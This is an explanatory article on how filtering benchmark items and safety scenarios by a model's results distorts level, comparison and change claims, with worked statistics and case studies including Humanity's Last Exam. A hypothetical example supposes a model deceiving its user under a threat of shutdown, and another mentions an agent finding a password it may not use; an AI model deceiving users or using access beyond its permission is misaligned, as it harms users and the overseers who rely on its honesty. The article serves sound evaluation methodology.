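# Outcome-dependent filtering of benchmark items and evaluation scenarios

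## What it means to choose test items by their results

Outcome-dependent filtering means keeping or dropping test material because of how a model performed on it. Many tests of AI systems are made this way. In an invented example of the problem this causes, a team writes 1,000 questions and runs one model on them once. The model answers 600 correctly and misses 400. The team discards the 600, publishes the 400 as a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can score a model), and reports that the model scores zero.

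The score of zero is accurate but almost uninformative, because any model, strong or weak, would have scored zero if the team had used it to pick the questions. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can miss a question once and answer it correctly the next time. Some of the 400 misses were probably bad luck, and if the team asks the same questions again, the model will likely get a few right even though it hasn't changed.

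Each of the 1,000 questions is an item, meaning one question or task that graders score separately. Tests of behaviour use scenarios, which are constructed situations where researchers observe what a model does as well as what it is able to do. For example, an agent might come across a password it has no permission to use. The candidate pool is the full set of items before anyone dropped any, here all 1,000 questions. The reference model is the model whose results decide which items stay. A fresh run is a new run on the kept items, with results that played no part in choosing them. A fresh run can measure how the model does on the 400 kept questions, which the team's original run cannot, but it does not measure how the model does on all 1,000.

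### Forms of the filter

The simplest rule is to keep only the items that a model failed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to build a test of expert-level academic questions. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts to stump leading models, which yielded about 13,000 questions for human review. Other tests use less strict versions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a collection that accepted a question only if at most three of five models answered it correctly. *AGORA* (2026), a test of reasoning over workplace documents, dropped only the tasks that all three models on its panel solved.

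Adversarial filtering is an automatic procedure that repeatedly removes or replaces material that is easy for a model. It can change the answer options while leaving the question unchanged. SWAG and its successor HellaSwag, two multiple-choice tests of common sense, combined a filtering model with text generators that produced the incorrect answers.

Researchers often filter scenarios in a pilot run before the main experiment. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a search that wrote questions in rounds and saved those that drew biased answers from a target model, aiming for 50 per model for each sensitive attribute, such as race. According to the paper, many of the questions it did not save were relevant and well made but happened not to draw a biased answer. A researcher who rewrites one scenario by hand until the model misbehaves is doing much the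 same thing, and the abandoned drafts belong to the candidate pool even if nobody kept a list of them.

Some teams do the opposite and drop items that no model solved, which is reasonable because such items can be broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines tasks with a 0% success rate from Terminal-Bench, where models work through a computer's command line. Fourteen had a faulty reference solution or checker, four others could be passed only by exploiting the checker, and another 78 may be truly difficult. Leaderboard results did not distinguish these groups. Among coding tasks used for training, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that over half of those never solved had tests that would fail even a correct fix. Dropping the never-solved tasks only partly fixes the problem, since it would remove 57 tasks with that defect but leave 85 others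 with the same defect that models sometimes solved. Keeping only the items that models fail is also risky, because it keeps broken items along with hard ones.

### Why test makers filter

The most common reason for filtering items by their results is saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed on it. By their index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of Humanity's Last Exam, gives saturation as the reason for creating the exam: models had passed 90% on an older standard test of broad knowledge, which left little room to measure further improvement. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial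 Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, from its composite index because models had saturated it. Dropping easy items is a quick way to make room to measure improvement, but not the only way. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in benchmarks with more items, and filtering makes a benchmark smaller.

Expert work is also expensive. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) relied on 42 specialists, with a median of 11 years' experience, to write and solve 160 accounting tasks and draw up the grading rubrics. If a set of tasks like that turns out too easy, picking out the hard ones costs far less than commissioning another set. Humanity's Last Exam offered contributors a $500,000 prize pool, and screening submissions with models also saved human reviewers from reading tens of thousands of easy ones.

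In safety research, the difficulty is that misbehaviour can be rare. If a model misbehaves in one ordinary scenario out of 1,000, a researcher who draws 2,000 at random can expect about two cases, far too few to study the behaviour or test a remedy. The search for bias-eliciting questions had this problem even though its procedure was built to find them. Some models showed bias so rarely that after 20 rounds the search had found fewer than the 50 questions required, and the researchers had to fill the gap for race with questions found on another model.

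Another reason to filter items, which has little to do with difficulty, is that a model may reach the right answer without doing what the test is meant to measure. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, discarded multiple-choice questions that two models both answered correctly, partly so that agents could not succeed on remembered knowledge alone. The aim is sensible, but the filter still depends on outcomes, and its effect on the scores is the same whatever the reason for using it.

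### Level, comparison and change claims

The harm the filter does depends on the kind of claim being made. A level claim is about how often one model succeeds or misbehaves. A comparison claim is about how two models differ. A change claim is about how a result moved after an intervention, such as new training or a new safety instruction. The 400 published questions affect each kind of claim differently.

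The model scored 60% on the 1,000 candidate questions and zero on the 400 that were published. On a new run, it would score above zero on the published questions, but probably well below 60%, because most of the easy questions have been removed. That new score would be a fair measure of the model on these 400 questions, but more runs on them would not measure its performance on all 1,000. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that low scores on their exam are partly by design.

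Removing questions that a model gets wrong raises its measured accuracy. *FUSE* (2026) tests ways of choosing the best of 50 answers to a question, using 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and leaves out those for which none of the answers was correct. An answer picked at random was right 52.1% of the time, which would be a badly inflated estimate of accuracy on the exam. But the exclusion is reasonable for the paper's purpose and helps the comparison, because every method of choosing fails equally when all 50 answers are wrong.

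Comparisons between models are unfair when one of them was used to filter the questions. Suppose a second model is exactly as good as the first and would also have answered 600 of the original 1,000 questions correctly, but a somewhat different 600. It scores higher on the published questions because it can answer some that the first model tends to miss. Running the first model again narrows the gap by removing the effect of bad luck, but doesn't close it, because the team selected the questions based on that model's particular weaknesses rather than those of models in general.

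Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, shows this happening on a real question bank. He took 11,990 four-option items from Ukraine's examination for judges, hid the questions, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 choose from the options alone. He then dropped the items it could guess reliably, which left 8,128. With the questions still hidden, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.204 on the remaining items, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 0.515. The filter explains only part of that gap, because GPT-5.6 is also better at spotting the plausible option. Weighting Ovcharov's scores on kept and dropped items by their shares of the bank puts GPT-5.6 ahead by roughly 0.60 to 0.40 on the full bank, so filtering widened its lead from about 0.2 to about 0.3.

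Two models that were not used in the filtering are safer to compare, but a model that resembles the reference model can share part of its handicap. In Ovcharov's data, the models whose blind guesses agreed more with Haiku's tended to lose more on the kept items. The correlation across twelve models is 0.892, but it falls to 0.577 without one outlier, so the pattern is only suggestive. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tried 18 filtering models and found that the ranking of the models under test changed with the choice of filter.

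The damage can be small. *AGORA* gave 102 of its discarded tasks to two models from outside the panel, which solved 92.2% and 95.1% of them, so the filter had mostly removed tasks that were also easy for models outside the panel. When the risk is clear, the simplest solution is to exclude the filtering models from the comparison. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) does this for a set of reading questions that three models had screened with the passage deleted. Those three models' scores without the passage were "low by construction", so the paper reports scores without the passage for eight other models instead.

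A claim that a change had an effect can be wrong even when only one model is involved. Suppose the team adds a sentence that has no effect to the model's instructions and runs the 400 questions again. The score rises from zero, and the sentence seems to have worked. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme result to be less extreme when measured again. Similarly, a safety researcher who keeps only the scenarios in which a model misbehaved, then applies a useless remedy, will see misbehaviour fall. Phan and colleagues warn readers of their exam that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress. In this case, the team can solve the problem by taking its "before" score from a fresh run as well. A useless sentence will then show no effect on average, although an effect that does appear may hold only for questions like the 400.

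### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers have a detailed vocabulary for this. ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies of Interventions) is a tool for judging studies in which nobody assigned the treatments at random. According to Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* (2025), reviewers who pool medical evidence have used it widely since its publication in 2016, and a second version came out in 2025. A reviewer answers factual "signalling questions" about a study, and the answers lead to a judgement of how far to trust a particular result.

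One part of the tool covers selection bias, which Sterne, Mathur and colleagues (2025) attribute in *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies* to "conditioning on a common effect of the intervention and the outcome". In the simplest case, conditioning means restricting the analysis to people who share some characteristic. This causes bias when the treatment and the outcome both influence that characteristic.

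Their example is folic acid, a vitamin supplement, and neural tube defects, which are malformations of the brain and spine. For practical reasons, many studies of whether folic acid prevents these defects looked only at babies born alive. But both folic acid and the defects affect whether a pregnancy ends in a live birth. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 pregnancies have the defect whether or not the mother takes folic acid, so the supplement does nothing to prevent it. Of those 10, suppose 6 reach live birth among women who take it and 4 among women who don't, while unaffected pregnancies are equally likely to reach live birth in both groups. A study of live births would count 6 affected babies against 4 and conclude that folic acid causes the defect. Even with every diagnosis correct, the study would be wrong because it left out the pregnancies that didn't end in a live birth.

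A filtered benchmark has the same structure.

| Medical study | Test of an AI model |
|---|---|
| Participants | Items or scenarios |
| Intervention | A model, or a safety method |
| Comparator | Another model, or the same model without the method |
| Outcome | Success or misbehaviour |
| Restriction to live births | Restriction to the items that passed the filter |

In the opening case, whether a question got into the benchmark depended on the outcome under only one of the models, which biases the comparison with the second. The change claim also fits if the team uses the selecting run as its "before" score, because inclusion then depends on the results without the new sentence but not on the results with it. Level claims don't fit in the table, because ROBINS-I judges estimates of an effect, which require a comparison. A single model's score is more like the result of an opinion poll with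 an unrepresentative sample.

Benchmark teams also have an advantage over medical researchers. Sterne and colleagues ask reviewers to imagine a "target trial", the hypothetical randomised experiment whose result would match the study's, apart from chance, if the study had no bias. In medicine that trial may be unethical or impossible, and it is usually never run. A patient ordinarily gets only one of the treatments, whereas a test item can be given to every model. For the 1,000 questions, the target trial is a run of both models on the whole candidate pool, which the team can do in an afternoon if it still has the 600 questions it discarded.

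## Calculating how much a filter distorts a result

The size of the distortion depends on how much of a model's failure on an item is bad luck. The calculation assigns each item a number p, the model's chance of solving that item on one run. An item with p = 0.9 is easy for the model, but the model still fails it one time in ten. One run shows only a success or a failure, so a close estimate of p for a single item takes many runs.

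### The expected score on a fresh run

Suppose a team keeps only the items that the reference model failed on every one of k runs. If the runs are independent, an item survives with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that it survives and that the model then solves it on a fresh run is p(1 − p)^k. Averaging each of these over the pool and dividing gives the score to expect on the kept items:

expected fresh score = E[p(1 − p)^k] / E[(1 − p)^k]

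Here E[ ] means the average over every item in the candidate pool, including the ones the filter drops.

For a filter that requires one failure, the formula simplifies. Write m for the average of p, which is the model's true accuracy on the pool, and Var(p) for the variance of p, a measure of how unequal the items are. The top of the fraction is E[p] − E[p²]. Since E[p²] equals m² + Var(p), the top equals m(1 − m) − Var(p), and dividing by 1 − m leaves

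expected fresh score = m − Var(p) / (1 − m)

Suppose a pool of 1,000 items contains 400 that are easy for the model (p = 0.9), 300 of medium difficulty (p = 0.5) and 300 that are hard (p = 0.1). The model's true accuracy on the pool is 54%. On the selection run, it fails about 40 easy items, 150 medium ones and 270 hard ones, so about 460 items go into the benchmark, with a recorded score of 0%. On a fresh run, it solves about 36 of those 40 easy items, 75 of the 150 medium ones and 27 of the 270 hard ones, which is 138 out of 460, or 30%. The short formula gives the same result, since Var(p) is 0.1104 and 0.54 − 0.1104/0.46 = 0.30.

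Requiring more failures pushes the fresh score down further.

| Failures required | Easy items kept | Middling items kept | Hard items kept | Total kept | Expected fresh score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 54% |
| 1 | 40 | 150 | 270 | 460 | 30% |
| 2 | 4 | 75 | 243 | 322 | 20.3% |
| 3 | 0 | 38 | 219 | 257 | 16.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 19 | 197 | 216 | 13.5% |

Requiring a second failure removes nearly all the easy items that the model failed the first time by bad luck, while middling items drop out more slowly. As more failures are required, the score approaches 10%, the model's chance of success on a hard item. A team can therefore require repeated failures to make sure that its items are hard, but this also makes the benchmark less representative of the pool. After four failures, hard items make up 91% of the benchmark, compared with 30% of the pool.

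These are expected values, and a fresh run on the 460 items would typically land within about two points of 30%. The formula also assumes that p is the same in the selecting run and the fresh one. If the team gives the model more time to think on the fresh run, or rewords the prompt, p changes and the 30% no longer applies.

### Chance and lasting difficulty

The recorded score of 0% is 54 points below the true accuracy. Chance accounts for 30 of those points, and a fresh run of the kept items removes that part of the error. The other 24 points remain however often the team reruns those items, because they are harder on average than the full set. To recover the 54%, the team also needs results from the dropped items, suitably weighted.

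How much of the shortfall is chance and how much is lasting difficulty depends on how much p varies between items. If all 1,000 items had p = 0.54, the variance would be zero and a fresh run on the kept items would give 54%, so the whole shortfall would be chance. If the model always solved 540 items and never solved the other 460, a fresh run would give 0% and the whole shortfall would be lasting difficulty. The selecting run would have about 540 right and 460 wrong in either case, so a team can't distinguish the two cases from that run alone, but it can by running the model again on the kept items.

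A model set always to choose its most likely next word can still fall outside the all-or-nothing situation, because its computation can differ slightly with the other requests a server is handling, so it may not repeat itself exactly. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran small models this way and compared repeated runs of the same prompt. Up to 9.8% of results changed between right and wrong on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with long answers, but at most 1.5% changed on tasks where the model only had to name a category. Such settings can therefore greatly reduce the chance part, but they don't always eliminate it.

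When a claim is about a change in accuracy, the chance part of the distortion appears as a false effect. A useless new instruction would seem to raise accuracy on the kept items by 30 points, from the recorded 0% to 30%. The lasting difficulty of those items matters when the intervention does work. Suppose a new method halves the model's chance of failure on every item. Accuracy rises from 54% to 77% on the full pool, a gain of 23 points, and from 30% to 65% on the 460 kept items, a gain of 35 points. Each gain is correct for its own set of items, but 35 points would be too high as an estimate for the full pool, even if the baseline were measured again.

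### A second model on the same items

Now add a second model that is also 54% accurate on the pool, and write q for its chance of solving an item. After a filter that requires one failure from the reference model, its expected score is

average of q − Cov(p, q) / (1 − m)

where Cov(p, q), the covariance, measures how far the two models find the same items hard. If their chances match on every item, the covariance equals Var(p) and the second model scores 30%. If their weaknesses are unrelated, the covariance is zero and it scores the full 54%, because to this model the kept items are just a random sample of the pool. A partial overlap gives something in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between p and q, and the same spread of difficulty for both models, the second model scores 42%.

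The two models are equally good, but the second appears to lead by between 30 and 54 points when compared with the reference model's recorded 0%. Rerunning the reference model reduces this lead to between 0 and 24 points. The remaining lead depends on the covariance, which can't be calculated from the two scores on the kept items. Requiring more failures increases the possible error. When items are kept only after four failures, the reference model scores 13.5% on a fresh run while a model with unrelated weaknesses still scores 54%, a false lead of about 40 points. This matters for Humanity's Last Exam, which kept questions that leading models had failed and then reported scores for those models alongside others.

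A filter can also raise the scores of models whose results were not used to build it. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested shortened benchmarks of 100 items, which other researchers had chosen using earlier models' results. They had aimed for a representative sample, with no preference for hard items. Ten newly trained models averaged 39.7% on the whole of ARC-C, a set of school science questions, and 46.2% on the 100 chosen items. On HellaSwag the shift was under two points. A statistical adjustment brought the ARC-C figure down to 42.3%, but scores still varied more than twice as much between otherwise identical models as on the full benchmark. Part of that extra variation comes from having only 100 items.

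### The classical formula for regression to the mean

Statisticians usually derive regression to the mean for measurements on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure. They assume that true values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ_b², and that every measurement adds an independent random error with variance σ_w². For a case that first measured x, the expected second measurement is

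μ + ρ(x − μ), where ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The ratio ρ is the reliability, the share of the variation between measurements that reflects real differences. Extreme cases stay where they were if the reliability is 1 and move all the way back to the mean if it is 0. *Regression to the mean* (2005) notes that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only a group chosen by its first measurement. Following up only the items that a model failed is an example of the second case.

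The formula also works for the 1,000 items. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.2484, of which 0.1104 comes from real differences between items, so the reliability is 0.444. A failure counts as x = 0, and 0.54 + 0.444 × (0 − 0.54) gives 0.30 again. The match is exact for a single run, even though right-or-wrong results don't follow a bell curve, because a single run has only two possible results and a straight line can always pass through two points. For repeated runs the classical formula is only an approximation. It gives 12.9% after four failures, where the correct figure is 13.5%, and as failures accumulate it approaches zero instead of 10%.

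The formula makes several other assumptions that are worth checking before using it on test results. The true values must not change between measurements. The errors must be independent, which fails if the same faulty answer key marks a correct answer wrong both times. The errors should also be equally large for every case, but a model's results vary most on items near p = 0.5 and hardly at all on items it nearly always solves.

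The analyst also has to estimate the reliability, and a wrong estimate can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the model scores 36% on the kept items with a new prompt. With the correct reliability of 0.444, the expected score without the new prompt is 30%, so the prompt helped by 6 points. An analyst who guessed a reliability of 0.2 would expect 43% and conclude that the prompt did harm. For studies of change, *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) proposes a test that doesn't require precise knowledge of the measurement error. It tests whether the results are inconsistent with the bias that the design alone would create. In the paper's examples, the conclusions could differ from the published ones.

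### A noisy filter in computer vision

The mean μ in the formula also has to be the mean of the pool the case came from. Two items with the same reading but from different pools have different expected true values, because each regresses towards its own pool's mean. This explains much of a 2019 puzzle about ImageNet, a widely used computer vision dataset of labelled photographs.

Recht and colleagues built a replica, ImageNet-v2, with new photographs, partly to check whether years of tuning had fitted models too closely to the original test images. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the replica, which was surprising because they had tried to make it equally easy. They showed each candidate photograph from Flickr to about ten paid annotators and recorded its selection frequency, the share of annotators who agreed that it fitted its label. They then picked photographs so that the selection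 frequencies matched those of the original images. Human judgements, not model results, decided which photographs stayed, but the arithmetic of a noisy filter is the same, and selection frequency strongly predicts whether models get an image right.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the problem to the small number of annotators. The original ImageNet images had already been through a quality filter, and the Flickr candidates had not. Suppose 75% of annotators accept an image. Its true selection frequency is probably lower than 75% if it comes from Flickr, where clear examples are rarer, and probably higher if it comes from ImageNet. Matching images by their observed selection frequencies therefore paired easier original images with harder new ones.

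In their analogy, one pile of coins is rigged to always land heads and another is fair. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins may land heads every time. No analysis of those flips can distinguish them from the rigged coins, but another ten flips would.

In a simplified version of the calculation with n annotators per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the replica has the intended selection frequencies, and the rest resembles unfiltered Flickr. Here α and β describe how selection frequencies vary among the Flickr images. Adding annotators reduces the bias but never quite eliminates it. If α and β both equal 2, ten annotators leave 29% of the replica effectively unfiltered, and forty leave 9%.

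To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new annotators. In the earlier measurements, the replica's average selection frequency had been slightly higher than the original's, at 73% against 71%. In the new ones it was lower, at 80.7% against 85.2%. They had also changed how they recruited annotators, which probably explains why both averages rose, so they also reanalyzed the earlier data. Repeating the matching there with five annotators per image instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points. This is strong evidence for their explanation because they changed only the amount of noise.

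They then estimated how much of the accuracy drop remained once the images were comparable. The drop averaged 11.7 points across the models they examined, and replacing the old readings with the new ones reduced it to 5.7. A general-purpose correction for the remaining noise brought it to 4.6, and a detailed statistical model of the noise brought it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. So the noisy filter accounts for roughly 8 of the 11.7 points. The last two figures depend on assumptions about the noise, though two different methods gave results about a point apart. The remaining gap could reflect some overfitting to the original images or real differences between the photographs. It could also be more of the same bias, because the calculation did not account for some annotators being stricter than others.

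The correction also changed comparisons between models. Before it, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with 1.13 extra points on the replica, which suggested that gains on the original carried over and even grew. After it, the figure was 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the filter may have produced the apparent extra gain for better models.

### The winner's curse

Researchers also select among whole scenarios, and they often report an effect. In an auction, the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Yes, it makes sense to do design analysis* (Gelman, 2017) describes a similar winner's curse in research, where attention goes to statistically significant comparisons (those too large to attribute easily to chance), which tend to overestimate the true effect.

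Suppose a safety researcher wants to know whether a threat of shutdown makes a model more likely to deceive its user. She writes ten variants of a scenario and runs each one 100 times with the threat and 100 times without. The threat actually makes no difference, and the model deceives the user 20% of the time either way. For each variant, the difference between the two deception rates has a standard error (typical chance error) of √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 5.7 percentage points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The variant with the largest measured effect will therefore show, on average, an effect of about 1.54 × 5.7 = 8.7 points, for instance roughly 24% deception with the threat and 16% without. If she runs that variant again, the expected effect is zero.

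The false effect grows slowly with the number of variants. With 100 variants, the multiplier rises only to 2.51 and the false effect to about 14 points. Increasing the number of runs to 400 per group would halve the 8.7-point false effect. If one group of 100 runs without the threat could serve as the comparison for all ten variants, the false effect would fall to about 6.2 points, because an error that all the variants share can't make one of them look better than the rest.

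The curse is weaker when some variants truly work better than others, because the winner is then more likely to have won on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, found in simulations that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. When the average true effect is zero, the winner's true effect is on average its measured effect multiplied by ρ, the reliability from the classical formula. If the ten variants' true effects had a standard deviation of 10 points, with the chance error still at 5.7, the reliability would be 0.76. The winner's measured effect would then average about 17.7 points, and its true effect about 13.4.

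A researcher who writes only one variant can introduce the same bias by reporting it only when the result is significant. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) measures this bias with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average absolute value of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. The ratio depends on power, the probability that a study finds a significant result when the effect is real. At 80% power the ratio is only 1.12, but exaggeration becomes a serious problem when power is below about 50%.

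With 100 runs in each group, the study of shutdown threats has 80% power to detect a true effect of about 16 points, but only 17% power to detect one of 5.7 points. An estimate must reach about 11 points to be significant, so if the true effect is 5.7 points, every significant estimate is at least nearly double the true effect, and the exaggeration ratio is about 2.5. The ratio is undefined when the true effect is zero, so the false effect of 8.7 points has to be stated in points.

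Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well under one percentage point. Even if the difference were a full point, the survey would be too small to measure it reliably. A statistically significant estimate from a survey of that size would exaggerate the difference about eightfold on average, and would have the wrong sign about one time in five.

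### Evidence from models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured the curse directly in systems that try to improve themselves. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions. The system scored them on a selection set, a small group of test items, and kept the best version if it beat the current one. The researchers could also score every version on up to 600 other items, which let them compare the winner's measured advantage with something close to its true advantage.

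They first drew selection sets of 8 to 256 items, picked the best rewrite in each round, and checked its lead over the round's average on items not used to make the choice. With 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the lead measured on the selection set was real, depending on the model and task. Across all set sizes, the formula for the winner's curse predicted the real share with an average error of 6 percentage points, or 3 when they replaced the normal distribution with the actual spread of effects. The formula's inputs came from the same experiments, so this tests its arithmetic more than its ability to forecast.

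Hu and Tang then ran complete loops under a plan they fixed in advance, reusing the same selection set for 20 rounds. The table shows averages over eight runs, in percentage points. The excess is the final score on the selection set minus accuracy on the 600 other items, and the real gain is the improvement on those other items. The TREC task is to sort questions by type, and the Banking77 task is to sort messages from bank customers. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

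| Task and model size | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 64 items | Excess, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 64 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The excess falls steeply on every task as the selection set grows, but the real gain increases with selection set size only on TREC. On Banking77, the loops with 16 items produced no real gain, even though their scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points.

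For changes accepted in the first round with 16 items, the formula predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, close to the observed 9.1, though its prediction for a single task could be off by several points. It predicted too much overstatement for changes accepted later, against a version that had itself won on the same items. The formula gave 9.7 points for these changes, but the observed average was 5.2. One likely reason is that luck has already inflated the current version's score, so a challenger needs a higher score to beat it. The errors still add up over many rounds, so a formula for one choice can't replace a test on fresh items at the end.

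The problem persisted when a newer model with 4 billion parameters started from already competent instructions. Over the first four loops with 16 items, reported gains averaged 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. These are small models working on short tasks with clear answers, and Hu and Tang did not test agents. They expect the curse to be larger where a model's behaviour varies from run to run, as long as that variation affects each candidate separately.

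Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, reached a similar result with prompts tuned on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The winning prompt's score on the items used to choose it could be inflated enough to change the choice between the tuned prompt and the default. Once someone has searched for the best prompt, its score on those items no longer shows how well the whole procedure of tuning and choosing would do on new ones, so they treat the two as separate questions.

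A small selection set can still be a sensible way to search. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a published tool that improves prompts by having a model reflect on its mistakes. For the same number of evaluations, GEPA's real gain on TREC was about 19 points whether it chose among prompts using 16 items or 256, because scoring each prompt on fewer items let it try more prompts. But with 16 items, the gain calculated from the scores used for selection was 38.8 points.

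## Checking a benchmark that keeps only what a reference model failed

The calculations above need facts about how a team chose its questions. For a published benchmark, a reader can look for them in the methods section and the appendices, in this order:

1. Which models did the filtering? Those models carry the full handicap, and close relatives may carry part of it.
2. How many attempts did each model have? A single failure may be bad luck, while repeated failures point to a hard question or a broken one.
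3. Did every model have to fail, or only some? The same candidate pool can yield a very hard test or a fairly ordinary one.
4. Do the filtering models appear in the results table? If so, the table is unfair to them.
5. Did the researchers run those models again on the finished benchmark? If the table reuses the selecting run, any later run will look like progress.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues name the filtering models in an appendix. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried each question before its contributor could submit it, and o1-mini and o1-preview also tried the questions that had no image. An exact-match question, where a model must supply the answer, passed the filter only if every model that tried it failed. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. About 24% of the 2,500 questions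 are multiple choice.

The appendix mentions no repeated attempts by the same model, but requiring several models to fail has a similar effect. If six models each have a 50% chance of solving a question, all six will fail it 1.6% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, all six will fail it 53% of the time. Most questions that passed the filter were therefore hard for all the models, or faulty.

Phan and colleagues also encouraged contributors to alter a question, for example by changing the number of answer choices, and try again when a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning. The 70,000 logged attempts may therefore include several versions of one question, and each new version was another opportunity for the models to answer wrongly by chance.

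Four of the six filtering models appear in the first results table.

| Model | Helped filter the questions? | Score in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% (text-only questions) |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% (text-only questions) |

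These scores come from fresh runs on the finished exam, so the exam passes the last check. Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores to variation between runs and to guessing on multiple-choice questions. They chose not to filter out the questions that models got right in the fresh runs. After the selecting run, expert reviewers also helped contributors refine the questions, and o3-mini replaced GPT-4o as the grader. Either change could have turned some wrong answers into right ones.

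Guessing could account for scores this low. Each multiple-choice question has at least five options, so a model that guessed at random would get up to 20% of them right, or up to 4.8% of the whole exam. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored below that, so the differences between their scores mean very little.

The comparison between o1 and o3-mini is more interesting, because o1 was used to filter the questions and o3-mini was not. On the text-only questions, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%. Most of that lead came from mathematics (18.6% to 7.4%) and physics (15.3% to 6.9%), while o1 was slightly ahead in chemistry and further ahead in the humanities. The filter would probably lower o1's scores in most subjects, so o3-mini was probably better at mathematics and physics, though it is hard to tell from this exam by how much. Grok 2 was not used for filtering either,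 and it did no better than the models that were, but it may have been a weaker model.

### What the rise from 2025 to 2026 shows

In August 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% on the exam and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. Of the four filtering models in the original table, o1 had scored highest, at 8.0%.

Regression to the mean explains almost none of that rise, because the early scores already came from fresh runs. The newer models have an advantage because nobody used them to choose the questions, but the 2025 models with the same advantage reached only 13.4%. Even if the filter caused o3-mini's whole lead over o1, that would explain about 6 points of the rise, which was more than 47 points. Most of the rise must have another cause, most likely that models became much better at answering these questions.

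The rise doesn't measure how much models improved at expert-level academic questions in general. About 57,000 of the logged attempts never reached the human reviewers, presumably in most cases because models could already answer them. Newer models had little room to improve on such questions, so the gain across all the questions contributors wrote would be smaller than the gain on the exam. For the same reason, Claude Fable 5 can probably answer more than 55.5% of everything contributors wrote.

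Two other problems are unrelated to the original filter. The questions have been public since early 2025, so later models may have seen some of them in training. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions to check for this. The public set has also changed since its release, because the organisers removed questions with major errors and questions whose answers were easy to find online. They identified the second group as questions that a model answered correctly with web search and incorrectly without it, which is another outcome-dependent filter. They report that scores were similar before and after removing these questions.

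Comparisons between two models from 2026 may still be slightly unfair, because newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models may share some weaknesses with the older versions used for filtering, whereas no Grok or DeepSeek models were used.

### SimpleQA's weaker rule

SimpleQA is OpenAI's test of short factual questions, each with a single correct answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe it as "adversarially collected against GPT-4 responses". Question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models and could keep a question if at least one answer was wrong. This rule was much weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, although the description makes them sound alike. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, GPT-3.5 replaced one of them to make the questions slightly easier.

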